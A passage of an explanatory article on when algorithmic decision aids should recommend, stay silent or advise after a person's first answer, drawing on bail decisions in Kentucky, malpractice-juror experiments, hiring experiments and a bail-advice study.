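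Hiding a narrow band of scores around 50% therefore loses very little information and removes the pressure to detain. The right width depends on how strong the judge's fear is. For a judge who never releases against an implied recommendation, the average loss is 0.354 when all scores are visible, compared with 0.375 for a judge who sees none. Hiding scores between about 40% and 60% lowers the fearful judge's loss to 0.340. The lowest possible loss is 0.333, because outcomes in this example are partly random. Hiding the same band from a judge with no fear would raise the loss from 0.333 to 0.336.

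The band of hidden scores should surround the decision threshold, which is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad. In the running case, the threshold is 20%, so a score of 50% is a strong reason to detain and there would be little point in hiding it.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The model assumes that a recommendation affects people beyond the information it carries. This is hard to test because most courts and hospitals introduce a prediction and a recommendation together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case where the prediction came first.

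Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants, who scored 14 or more. The scoring did not change. If recommendations matter only for the predictions they convey, a judge who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before.

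Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. Before the change, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half, and it rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

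A second comparison looks at defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Crossing from high to moderate raised the chance of release without money by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 points after it. The label changed at the boundary in both periods, but the recommendation changed there only after the law, so the difference of 6.2 points estimates the recommendation's effect. That is about 40% of the release rate for defendants with a score of 14, which was 16%.

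The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could explain part of the increase. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect grew only slightly after the law, which implies that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a label.

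Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", so paperwork is an unlikely explanation. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright's own interpretation that some of the blame for a lenient decision may now go to the legislature. But judges may also have felt a duty to follow the legislature's view of how to weigh the two errors. Albright's study separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction but cannot separate these two motives.

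Albright's account of blame also differs from McLaughlin and Spiess's. In their model, the judge's penalty for a bad release is c_II whether the machine recommended release or made no recommendation. A recommendation to release can therefore change behaviour only by raising the penalty for needless detention, and hardly anyone ever discovers a needless detention. Albright instead assumes that the penalty for a bad release is smaller when the machine recommended release than when it made no recommendation.

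Judicial elections provide more direct evidence about public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. The timing fits a temporary increase in Δ_II, but it would also fit judges becoming harsher before an election, whatever the machine recommends.

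### How jurors judge doctors who overrule an AI

Experiments with members of the public acting as jurors measure one source of blame more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the case involved an AI and, if so, what it had found.

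In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. The share fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist slightly, while wrongly overruling it did much more harm to the radiologist's case.

These figures suggest a large but limited extra cost. Overruling the AI raised the share of unfavourable verdicts by about a third. Suppose a radiologist normally considers a missed finding four times as bad as a needless follow-up, solely because of the risk of a lawsuit. If overruling the AI made a miss a third worse, the radiologist's threshold for ordering a follow-up would fall from 20% to about 16%. That would matter for borderline patients, but the extra cost is far smaller than the unlimited one in the toy example. Doctors may, however,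 fear a lawsuit more than these verdicts justify.

An earlier experiment varied whether the AI's advice was conventional. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports how 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no extra protection, Medical Xpress (2021) reports. Participants cared both about standard practice and about whether the doctor followed the AI, and a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice satisfied only the first concern.

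How doctors work with the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study of 282 people, based on the same missed brain bleed. In this version, a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share was 53% when the radiologist made the same mistake but had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

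The participants all judged written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, and most malpractice cases settle before a jury is involved. The experiments also measured the blame doctors might face, not how doctors respond to it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues that doctors do respond, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests and the anxiety they cause as a result.

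### What the designer needs to know

The best cut-offs depend on Δ, which designers seldom know. It may vary between judges, and the election study suggests that it may even vary from month to month for the same judge. In the toy example, however, a wrong guess about Δ does limited damage, and offering a neutral option matters more than choosing its exact boundaries. If the designer divides M into equal thirds, which would be best for a judge with no fear, but the judge never releases against advice, the loss is 0.111 instead of 0.100. If the designer makes the opposite mistake, the loss is 0.090 instead of 0.083.

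The judge also needs to know the rule. If the designer raises the cut-off for recommending detention from 1/2 to 2/3 without telling the judge, a recommendation to release will seem more reassuring than it should. For a judge who never releases against advice, the loss is then 0.174, which is worse than the 0.167 if the judge is told but still better than the original 0.188.

McLaughlin and Spiess's general results about cut-offs assume that the person's and the machine's private information is independent, given the facts they share. This is plausible when a judge questions a defendant and the machine analyses old records, but less so when a radiologist and an AI examine the same scan. If the machine has little information that the person lacks, its advice adds little, but the person still fears overruling it, so the case for withholding the advice is stronger.

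The weakest assumption is that people risk no blame for their decisions when the machine gives no recommendation. Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky had risk levels but no recommendations, and they set money bail for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants. If they did so partly to avoid blame for a bad release, withholding a recommendation would leave that fear in place, while a recommendation to release could reduce it. The neutral option would then do less good than the toy example suggests. None of the juror experiments included an AI that had examined the case and offered no opinion, so they don't show how people would judge a doctor who used one. A judge may also infer something about the defendant from the lack of a recommendation, especially if the machine withholds them mainly in risky cases.

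### Removing the blame instead

A court or hospital could leave the advice alone and try to remove the penalty for overruling it. In the toy example, this works better than redesigning the advice. For a judge who never releases against advice, the best two-way rule gives a loss of 0.167, and removing the fear of overruling the advice would lower the loss to 0.125. With a neutral option, removing that fear lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.083. But the designer of an algorithm usually has no power over malpractice law or judicial elections, and legal reform would not reduce loss aversion.

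*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) considers shielding doctors from malpractice liability when they use AI tools. A shield only for doctors who follow the AI would make overruling it relatively riskier and so worsen recommendation dependence. A shield for every doctor who uses the AI would remove the penalty for overruling, but it could also make doctors too willing to take risks. Suppose half of a doctor's concern about missed findings comes from the threat of a lawsuit. In the running case, full immunity would reduce the personal cost of a miss from 4 to 2 and raise the threshold for a follow-up from 20% to 33%. The doctor would then send home a patient with a 30% risk whom the hospital would want to test.

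The aim should therefore be to treat a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI the same as one who makes the same mistake without it. Reading the scan twice comes close to this, since 53% of participants blamed the radiologist in the 2026 study, compared with 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants. A second reading also takes up the radiologist's time.

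Lawyers can also tell jurors how often the AI is wrong. Brown University reports that this made participants more sympathetic to radiologists. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. A third is well below the 56% who sided with the patient when the radiologist worked without AI, so the information may reduce blame for the mistake itself as well as the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

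Removing all pressure to follow advice could also make some decisions worse. Radiologists and recruiters in the earlier experiments gave advice too little weight even though they had no lawsuits to fear, and personal consequences for overruling the machine push people to give it more. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that recommendation dependence can improve decisions when the person and the designer disagree about how serious each type of error is. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to require money bail less often, and its recommendation led them to do so without giving them new information about defendants whose risk levels they already knew.

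## Recommending only where people would otherwise err

The rules in the previous section assume that people follow advice because overruling it has a personal downside. McLaughlin and Spiess dropped that assumption in a second framework, first published in 2024 and revised in November 2026. They start from what a person would decide after each message the system could send, whatever their reason. The approach comes from statistics, where researchers use it to analyse trials in which some patients refuse their assigned treatment.

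### Potential decisions

Consider a manager who must accept or reject a job applicant. A system can recommend hiring, recommend against it, or stay silent. The manager's potential decisions are what they would do in each of these three situations. Nobody ever observes more than one of them, because the system sends only one message about each applicant. There are eight possible patterns, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four response types:

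| Response type | After "don't hire" | After silence | After "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | reject | reject | reject |
| Ignore | hire | hire | hire |
| Comply | reject | reject | hire |
| Comply | reject | hire | hire |
| Defy | hire | reject | reject |
| Defy | hire | hire | reject |
| Change | hire | reject | hire |
| Change | reject | hire | reject |

The same manager can respond differently to different applicants, for example by ignoring advice about engineers and complying with advice about salespeople.

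The framework becomes manageable if we assume monotonicity, which means that a recommendation can move the manager only towards the recommended action. This rules out Defy and Change. For each applicant, the outcome of any message then depends only on the manager's active decision (what they do when the system gives no recommendation) and whether they comply.

Monotonicity limits the designer as well as the manager. A system that recommended hiring bad applicants would give managers a good reason to defy it. If a system made recommendations only about bad applicants, any recommendation would indicate a bad applicant. A manager might then sensibly reject applicants whether the system recommended hiring or rejecting them, but hire when it made no recommendation.

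### What a recommendation is worth

McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation rule into two parts:

value of a rule = triage effect + response effect

The triage effect is the result if the manager followed every recommendation and, when the system gave none, decided as they would if it did not exist. The response effect is the change in that result when the manager overrides a recommendation or, given none, decides differently than they would if the system did not exist. Either departure can improve or worsen the result.

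Triage divides cases between person and machine. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for doing this. It estimates how often the person and the algorithm would each err on a particular case, ranks the cases by the difference, and gives the algorithm those where its advantage is greatest. The researchers tested the rule on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose damage from diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm that handled every image had one of 4%. The best division of the images lowered it to about 3.5%. The algorithm's accuracy varied widely between images, with no errors on about 40% of them but poor results on a small group. Giving the algorithm the easy images also let more doctors examine each difficult one.

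A triage rule can also be applied to recommendations, so that the system gives advice only where the algorithm's choice is better on average than the unassisted decision. This is the best possible rule if people follow all advice and receiving none does not change their decisions.

The automation benchmark needs stronger conditions. It is the best rule if people always follow recommendations and at least one of two other conditions holds: the system cannot stay silent, or people on their own never do better than the recommended action in any group of cases the algorithm can distinguish. When a manager has useful private information, these requirements are usually not met.

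Suppose an algorithm cannot tell five applicants apart, and three of them are good. The automation benchmark recommends hiring all five. But two of the good applicants are engineers, whom the manager would hire anyway because the manager knows that engineers are always good. The recommendation can change the decision only for the other three, of whom one is good. "Don't hire" is therefore better advice, provided the manager ignores it for the engineers. The manager then makes four right decisions out of five, compared with three when following the recommendation to hire. In general, the recommendation should depend on the average quality of the applicants whose hiring decision it changes, whereas the automation benchmark uses the average of all applicants.

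Dieckow and Murena (2026) reach a similar conclusion for tasks with several steps, in which an AI suggests actions and the user may reject them. They find that suggesting the best action for the task can leave the user worse off than giving no help. For instance, a user who accepts the first steps of a good plan and then abandons it may end up worse off than if they had followed their own plan throughout. The paper's method therefore estimates both which suggestions the user will accept and what the user will do after rejecting one.

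### An experiment with 25 applicants

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their reasoning in a preregistered online experiment. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants, who were either good or bad. Participants earned $2.04, plus a $2 bonus if a randomly selected decision was right, so hiring a bad applicant cost them as much as rejecting a good one.

An applicant's role and personality type together determined whether they were good. Participants saw the role and the algorithm used the personality type. Participants could also consult a chart of the whole pool, which had the following composition:

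| Personality type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Good in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good | 2 bad | 1 bad | 2 of 5 |
| B | 2 good | 2 good | 1 bad | 4 of 5 |
| C | 2 good | 2 good | 1 bad | 4 of 5 |
| D | 2 good | 2 good | 1 good | 5 of 5 |
| E | 2 good | 2 bad | 1 good | 3 of 5 |

Someone who knew only the role could get 76% of decisions right by hiring everyone except the Communications applicants. An algorithm that used only the personality type could match that by hiring everyone except type A applicants.

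McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. The control group received no recommendations. The predictive algorithm was the automation benchmark. The triage algorithm gave the same recommendations as the predictive algorithm, except that it gave none for types B and C, where a participant who used the role properly would make no mistakes. The complementary algorithm recommended the best decision for the applicants of each type who were not engineers, which changed the recommendation for type E from "hire" to "don't hire". Complementary triage combined the triage and complementary approaches.

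The table shows how the 1,083 participants did. It also gives the triage effect and the best possible score for someone who combined the role and the message perfectly. Both follow from the applicant pool and the control group's decisions.

| Condition | A | B and C | D | E | Triage effect | Best possible | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | silence | silence | silence | silence | 69.5% | 76% | 69.5% |
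| Predictive | don't hire | hire | hire | hire | 76% | 84% | 76.2% |
| Triage | don't hire | silence | hire | hire | 75% | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary | don't hire | hire | hire | don't hire | 72% | 92% | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | don't hire | silence | hire | don't hire | 71% | 96% | 80.1% |

Participants with the predictive algorithm did no better than the algorithm alone. They overrode about a fifth of its recommendations, but the gains and losses cancelled out. With each of the other three algorithms, participants achieved complementarity, scoring significantly above both the control group and the 76% that humans or the algorithm could reach alone.

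If people follow the complementary algorithm exactly, they do worse than with the predictive one, because they reject two good engineers of type E to avoid two bad salespeople and also miss a good Communications applicant. But participants usually hired the engineers anyway, so the response effect was almost 10 percentage points with the complementary algorithm, compared with about 4 with triage and zero with the predictive algorithm.

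### Why silence did not win

Complementary triage had the highest potential. A flawless participant would have made only one mistake with it, rejecting the type E Communications applicant. In practice, it scored 1.5 points lower than the complementary algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two algorithms differ only on types B and C, where one recommends hiring and the other makes no recommendation. Making no recommendation is better in theory because, among these types, all the salespeople are good and all the Communications applicants are bad, so participants could choose correctly from the role alone. But they did not use the role consistently. Most of the control group's choices resemble probability matching, which means hiring from a role about as often as its applicants are good. If 60% of salespeople are good, hiring all of them is right 60% of the time, while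 hiring a random 60% of them is right only 52% of the time.

Control participants made the right decision for 77% of type B and C applicants, whereas "hire" is right for 80% of them. So even an imperfect recommendation was at least as good as leaving participants to decide as they would have unaided. To do better, participants who received no recommendation had to infer that the applicant was type B or C, and then realise that the role was decisive for both types. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the rule's complexity hurt participants' performance.

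Many participants did not understand their algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess excluded about 35% of the 1,675 people who started the survey because they failed questions about the task. Of the 961 remaining participants who received recommendations, 376 (39%) gave at least one wrong answer about how their algorithm worked. Only the 585 who answered correctly achieved complementarity with any algorithm, and the advantage of the redesigned algorithms was larger among them than in the full sample. The two groups did equally well with the predictive algorithm.

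A designer who expects users to understand little about the system therefore has less to gain from altering or withholding advice. The comparison does not prove that misunderstanding caused the poor results, since people who misread the questions may also have paid less attention to the task. Better training might help, but these participants had an on-screen explanation of the algorithm with each decision, and real users may have less. However, a manager who works with a system for months has more time to learn its rules than someone who makes 25 decisions in twelve minutes.

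### Learning from mistakes

The experiment's designers knew exactly what private information participants had and how it related to the outcome. Real employers seldom know this, but they may have records of hiring decisions from before the system existed. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule that needs only these records and an assumption about compliance.

An unassisted decision is a mistake if the opposite decision would have been better. The assumption is that people are at least κ times as likely to comply when they would otherwise have made a mistake as when they would have been right. At κ = 1, they must be at least as likely to comply in the first case as in the second. At κ = 0, there is no restriction, so people might comply only when the advice changes a right decision to a wrong one.

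Suppose managers hire some applicants of a given type, and a share m of those hires turn out to be bad. A recommendation not to hire reverses some of these decisions. If managers comply with probability q when their own decision would have been right, and κq when it would have been wrong, the expected gain per applicant from avoiding bad hires is κq × m × c_II. The expected loss from turning away good applicants is q × (1 − m) × c_I. The recommendation helps when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which gives the first condition. The second condition follows in the same way for applicants whom managers reject.

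recommend "don't hire" if the share of bad applicants among those hired is at least c_I / (c_I + κc_II)

recommend "hire" if the share of good applicants among those rejected is at least c_II / (c_II + κc_I)

The system gives no recommendation if neither condition holds. If both hold, it gives the recommendation with the larger guaranteed gain, which also depends on how many applicants managers hire and reject. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result if responses are monotonic, at least some people comply when they would otherwise have erred, and introducing the system does not make people's own decisions worse on average.

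The rule is identical to triage when κ = 1. A higher κ lowers both thresholds, so the rule gives more advice, because people will reject more of the advice that would have harmed them. Lowering κ has the opposite effect.

With equal error costs, both thresholds are 1 / (1 + κ), which is 67% for κ = 0.5, 50% for κ = 1 and 33% for κ = 2. The table applies these thresholds to the control group's decisions.

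| Type | Hired | Good among rejected | Bad among hired | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 6% | 43% | silence | silence | don't hire |
| B | 68% | 52% | 7% | silence | hire | hire |
| C | 65% | 58% | 8% | silence | hire | hire |
| D | 68% | 100% | 0% | hire | hire | hire |
| E | 67% | 53% | 36% | silence | hire | hire |

Type D gets a recommendation at every value of κ above zero. All type D applicants are good, so advice to hire them cannot overturn a correct rejection. For type E, both conditions hold when κ is 2, but "hire" has the larger guaranteed gain.

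The κ = 1 rule is a different triage rule from the one in the experiment, which assumed that participants would use the role perfectly when the system made no recommendation. The control data show what they actually did. If participants followed the κ = 1 rule exactly and decided on type A applicants as the control group did, they would be right about 78% of the time. Nobody has tested how people would respond to this rule.

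Sampling error matters near the thresholds. Types B and C are identical in the pool, yet in the control group 52% of rejected type B applicants and 58% of rejected type C applicants were good. With κ = 0.8, the threshold would be 56%, so the system would give advice on type C but not type B.

How bad each error is can matter as much as κ. Suppose a bad hire is four times as bad as a missed good one, the same ratio as in the running court case. With κ = 1, a recommendation to hire requires that 80% of rejected applicants be good, while a recommendation not to hire requires only that 20% of hired applicants be bad. The system would recommend against hiring types A and E, recommend hiring type D, and make no recommendation for B and C, as the complementary triage algorithm does. This calculation keeps the control group's decisions fixed, although managers who feared bad hires more would probably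 hire fewer people to begin with.

### Do people comply more when they would have erred?

Uncertainty could make κ greater than 1, because people who are unsure make more mistakes and may also change their minds more easily. Researchers can check this by recording a person's answer before and after advice. In a task with two options, advice that contradicts the person's first answer is right exactly when that answer was wrong.

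*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two usual measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people change after correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people keep after wrong advice. Dividing relative AI reliance by one minus relative self-reliance therefore gives an estimate of κ.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where they were wrong and 20% of those where they were right. The implied κ is 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for the knee MRI study in the first section and about 1.5 for the colitis study.

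On average, the premise holds, but not strongly. People still kept two-thirds of the wrong answers that the AI contradicted. Berger and colleagues also found that strong and weak performers did not differ systematically in how they used advice, although weak performers had more to gain from following it. Explanations did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong.

Other experiments found weaker selectivity. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to follow the AI whether or not it was right. If people adopt 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, for example, κ is only 1.1. Participants who took longer to decide kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong, so extra thought seems to have made them follow the AI less often without clearly making them more selective.

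*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes naïve advice weighting as a reason for poor selectivity. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. This habit would not necessarily push κ below 1. Suppose a manager gives the algorithm a weight of 40% and hires when the combined probability of a good applicant is at least 50%. If the algorithm says 80%, a manager whose own estimate is 40% switches to hiring, but one whose estimate is 20% does not. Compliance is still more common among unsure managers, but it is less selective than it could be, because managers give too little weight to decisive private information and too much to a guess.

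Even selective overriding can add more errors than it removes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because right advice was three times as common, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants agreed with the AI more often when the researchers added explanations and separate advice for each type of input, but they did not become detectably better at overriding it when it was wrong.

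An average κ may also lead to a poor choice of rule. A designer who took κ = 1.7 from Berger and colleagues and applied it to the control group in the hiring experiment would use a threshold of 37% and end up with the predictive algorithm, which had the lowest score of the four. The rule would select the better complementary algorithm only if κ were above about 4. Participants in that experiment were far more selective than average about the engineers, whose quality they knew for certain. A designer cannot tell from records of unassisted decisions when people have such knowledge.

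### The missing half of the records

The experimenters could easily apply the rule to the control group because they knew the quality of every applicant. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so it can estimate how many of its hires were mistakes, but not how many rejected applicants would have been good. This is called the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

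Ordinary records can support a recommendation against hiring, because the condition for making one depends on the people the employer hired. A recommendation to hire needs further evidence or assumptions. Similarly, a court's records can identify groups in which judges release too many people but not, by themselves, groups in which judges detain too many.

It is risky to fill the gap by assuming that rejected applicants resemble hired ones with the same records. The manager may have rejected someone for a poor interview, which the algorithm has no data on. An algorithm trained on that assumption would overestimate the quality of rejected applicants and recommend hiring too often.

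The designer also needs records of decisions made without the system. These become harder to collect once everybody uses it, so an organisation that plans to withhold advice selectively should record unassisted decisions before introducing the system, or keep some cases free of advice afterwards.

### Randomising the recommendations

An experiment can replace the assumption about compliance with data, and it can also avoid much of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how, using the Dane County trial. Suppose a court hides the recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and shows it in another 1,000:

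| | Released and behaved | Released and offended | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 550 | 130 | 320 |
| Recommendation shown | 560 | 140 | 300 |

Random assignment gives the two groups about the same number of harmless defendants. If the judge releases ten more of them after seeing the recommendation, needless detentions fall by ten. If the recommendation also adds ten bad releases, the weighted total of errors stays the same when both errors have equal weight. It rises by 30 when a bad release has a weight of 4 and a needless detention a weight of 1. The court can calculate this change without knowing how any detained defendant would have behaved. The method gives only the difference between the two groups' totals, not either total, and it requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

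The same comparison within smaller groups shows where advice helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to choose a rule for when to show the assessment, counting both errors equally and using new criminal activity as the bad outcome. They considered only rules that changed in a consistent direction as the risk scores rose. The best one withheld the assessment in the vast majority of cases, showing it only when a defendant had fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, as well as a warning flag for violent crime. This rule reduced the judge's error rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing the assessment. A rule chosen for doing best in one set of cases also tends to do somewhat worse in new ones.

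McLaughlin and Spiess propose a similar strategy for comparing several recommendation rules. The designer randomly assigns cases to the rules, finds which rule gave the best results for each type of case, and combines the recommendations that worked best. The designer does not need to estimate κ or even know who complied.

This strategy has its own assumption, invariance, which is that a person's response to a recommendation does not depend on the rule that produced it. McLaughlin and Spiess applied the strategy to their experiment by choosing, for each personality type, the message from the condition with the highest accuracy on that type. These were "don't hire" for A, no recommendation for B and C, and "hire" for D and E. Together they form the triage algorithm, which was already one of the five conditions and scored 78.8%, compared with 81.6% for the complementary algorithm.

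Without sampling error, this could not happen if invariance held, because combining the best messages would do at least as well as every tested rule. Some of the gap may come from chance, since picking the highest of several noisy results favours lucky ones. But the gap is 2.8 points and both scores have standard errors below one point, so a failure of invariance probably explains part of it. "Hire" meant type D alone under complementary triage, D or E under triage, and anything except A under the predictive algorithm, so an attentive participant had good reason to respond to it differently in each system. Messages that work well in separate systems may therefore work less well when combined.

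Responses may also depend on how often people see recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds to recommendations only after receiving them in a large enough share of cases. It also considers the possibility that too many recommendations exhaust the judge's capacity to respond. In either case, the response measured in a trial that shows advice in half of all cases may differ from the response under the final policy. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, find that two common trial designs give biased estimates when people change with experience, whether they grow too trusting, tire of alerts or learn when the algorithm is reliable.

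A safer test randomly assigns each person one policy to use throughout, as the hiring experiment did. A court system would need many judges, rather than many cases from a few, and each judge would have to work under one policy long enough to get used to it. The Dane County trial randomised cases instead. Its judge saw the assessment about half the time, but the rule chosen from the trial would show it only rarely, so even the estimated gain of one percentage point may not hold under that rule.

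## Letting the person answer first, then advising selectively

Under the rules in the previous section, the system chooses a message from the facts of the case alone. If the person records an answer before seeing any advice, the system can use that answer too. Advice that agrees with the answer is unlikely to change it, so the system mainly has to decide whether to contradict it. The answer may also reflect information the system lacks.

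Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system of this kind for bail predictions. Green and Chen's 2019 bail experiment partly motivated the work. Participants in that experiment estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 66% of cases, the participant's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36% of cases it was more accurate, and about a third of the time seeing the algorithm's estimate then made the final answer worse.

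### How the system chooses when to advise

The system handles each defendant in four steps:

1. The participant reads a short description of the defendant and estimates, to the nearest 10%, the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial.
2. A risk model makes its own estimate without using race or gender. Its training data covered 47,141 released defendants, of whom 29.8% violated the terms of their release.
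3. A separate advising policy takes the description and both estimates, and determines whether the participant sees the model's estimate.
4. A participant who sees it can revise their answer. Otherwise, the first estimate stands.

The advising policy is a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without advice. They labelled an example "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do, as it was in a third of the examples. They then enlarged the dataset to about 81,000 examples by slightly changing defendants' ages and simulating more human estimates. They set the policy to advise when the forest's score exceeded 0.42, so that it advised on a third of the training examples.

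A defendant either violates the terms or does not, so under these labels the lower of two estimates counts as closer to the outcome whenever the defendant complies. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%, and the algorithm estimates 30% while the participant estimates 10%. The participant will be closer 70% of the time, so a well-trained policy gives no advice. But the algorithm's estimate is correct, and a court using the running case's 20% threshold should detain this defendant. If the participant had estimated 50%, the algorithm would be closer 70% of the time and the policy would show the algorithm's estimate.

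A policy that learned the labels perfectly would therefore advise people to lower their estimates unless the risk was above 58%, and to raise them only when it was above 42%. Most defendants' risk is below 42%, so most of the advice would be to lower estimates.

### An experiment with five kinds of timing

Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person assessed 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800 predictions, and earned more for accurate ones. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five arms. Participants received no advice in the first arm, advice on every case in the second, advice at random times in the third, and advice chosen by the learned policy in the fourth. The fifth arm used the defendant's actual behaviour to show the algorithm's estimate exactly when it was closer than the participant's.

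The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the squared error. For example, someone who estimates a 70% risk for a defendant who then violates the terms scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. "Advice adopted" is how often participants switched to exactly the algorithm's estimate when it differed from their own. In the last two columns, estimates above 30% count as predictions of high risk.

| Advice after the first answer | Share of predictions with advice | Quadratic score | Advice adopted | False positives | False negatives |
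|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random times | 25% | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned policy | 37% | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Perfect timing | 39% | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The learned policy slightly outperformed constant advice, but participants still scored below the algorithm alone, which reached about 0.80. Participants did better than the algorithm on a linear score, 1 minus the error, with 0.62 against about 0.60. The linear score favours low estimates, because the best estimate for anyone with a risk below 50% is zero, so a policy that pushes estimates down does well on it.

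The score of 0.825 shows that timing matters, but no real policy could reach it the same way, because the advice in that arm always pointed towards what the defendant went on to do. Nobody knows that when a judge sets bail.

### Whether people follow advice more when it is rare

Participants adopted the learned policy's advice more than twice as often as constant advice. Most of this increase also appeared in the random arm, where participants adopted 68.3% of the advice even though they had been told that its timing was random. The learned policy's adoption rate was five percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Good timing therefore did little to make people follow advice more often, but it improved the advice they followed. The algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome in 65% of the cases where the learned policy showed it, compared with 52% in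 the random arm and 42% with constant advice.

The random arm also advised on fewer predictions than the learned policy, so the difference between their scores does not reflect timing alone. If the benefit of random advice grew in proportion to its frequency, giving it on 37% of predictions would have produced a score of about 0.772. Better timing would then explain only a third of the gap between 0.755 and 0.781. By the same rough calculation, timing would explain four-fifths of the gap on the linear score.

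People may have followed random advice so readily partly because of its wording, not just its rarity. The constant arm showed only the algorithm's prediction. The random arm attributed the prediction to "your algorithmic assistant", and the learned policy's message also warned participants that their own estimate was likely to be far off.

Noti and Chen therefore looked within the random arm, where everyone saw the same wording, and found that participants who received less advice adopted more of it (a correlation of −0.23). But the system gave no advice when a participant's estimate matched the algorithm's, so participants who tended to agree with the algorithm received less advice. They may also have been more willing to follow advice regardless of how much they received.

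Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, ran a cleaner test. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option first and could change it after reading advice written by a language model. One group received advice on every decision, while the other received none on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the experiment. All the advice was sound. The researchers measured how often people accepted it on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

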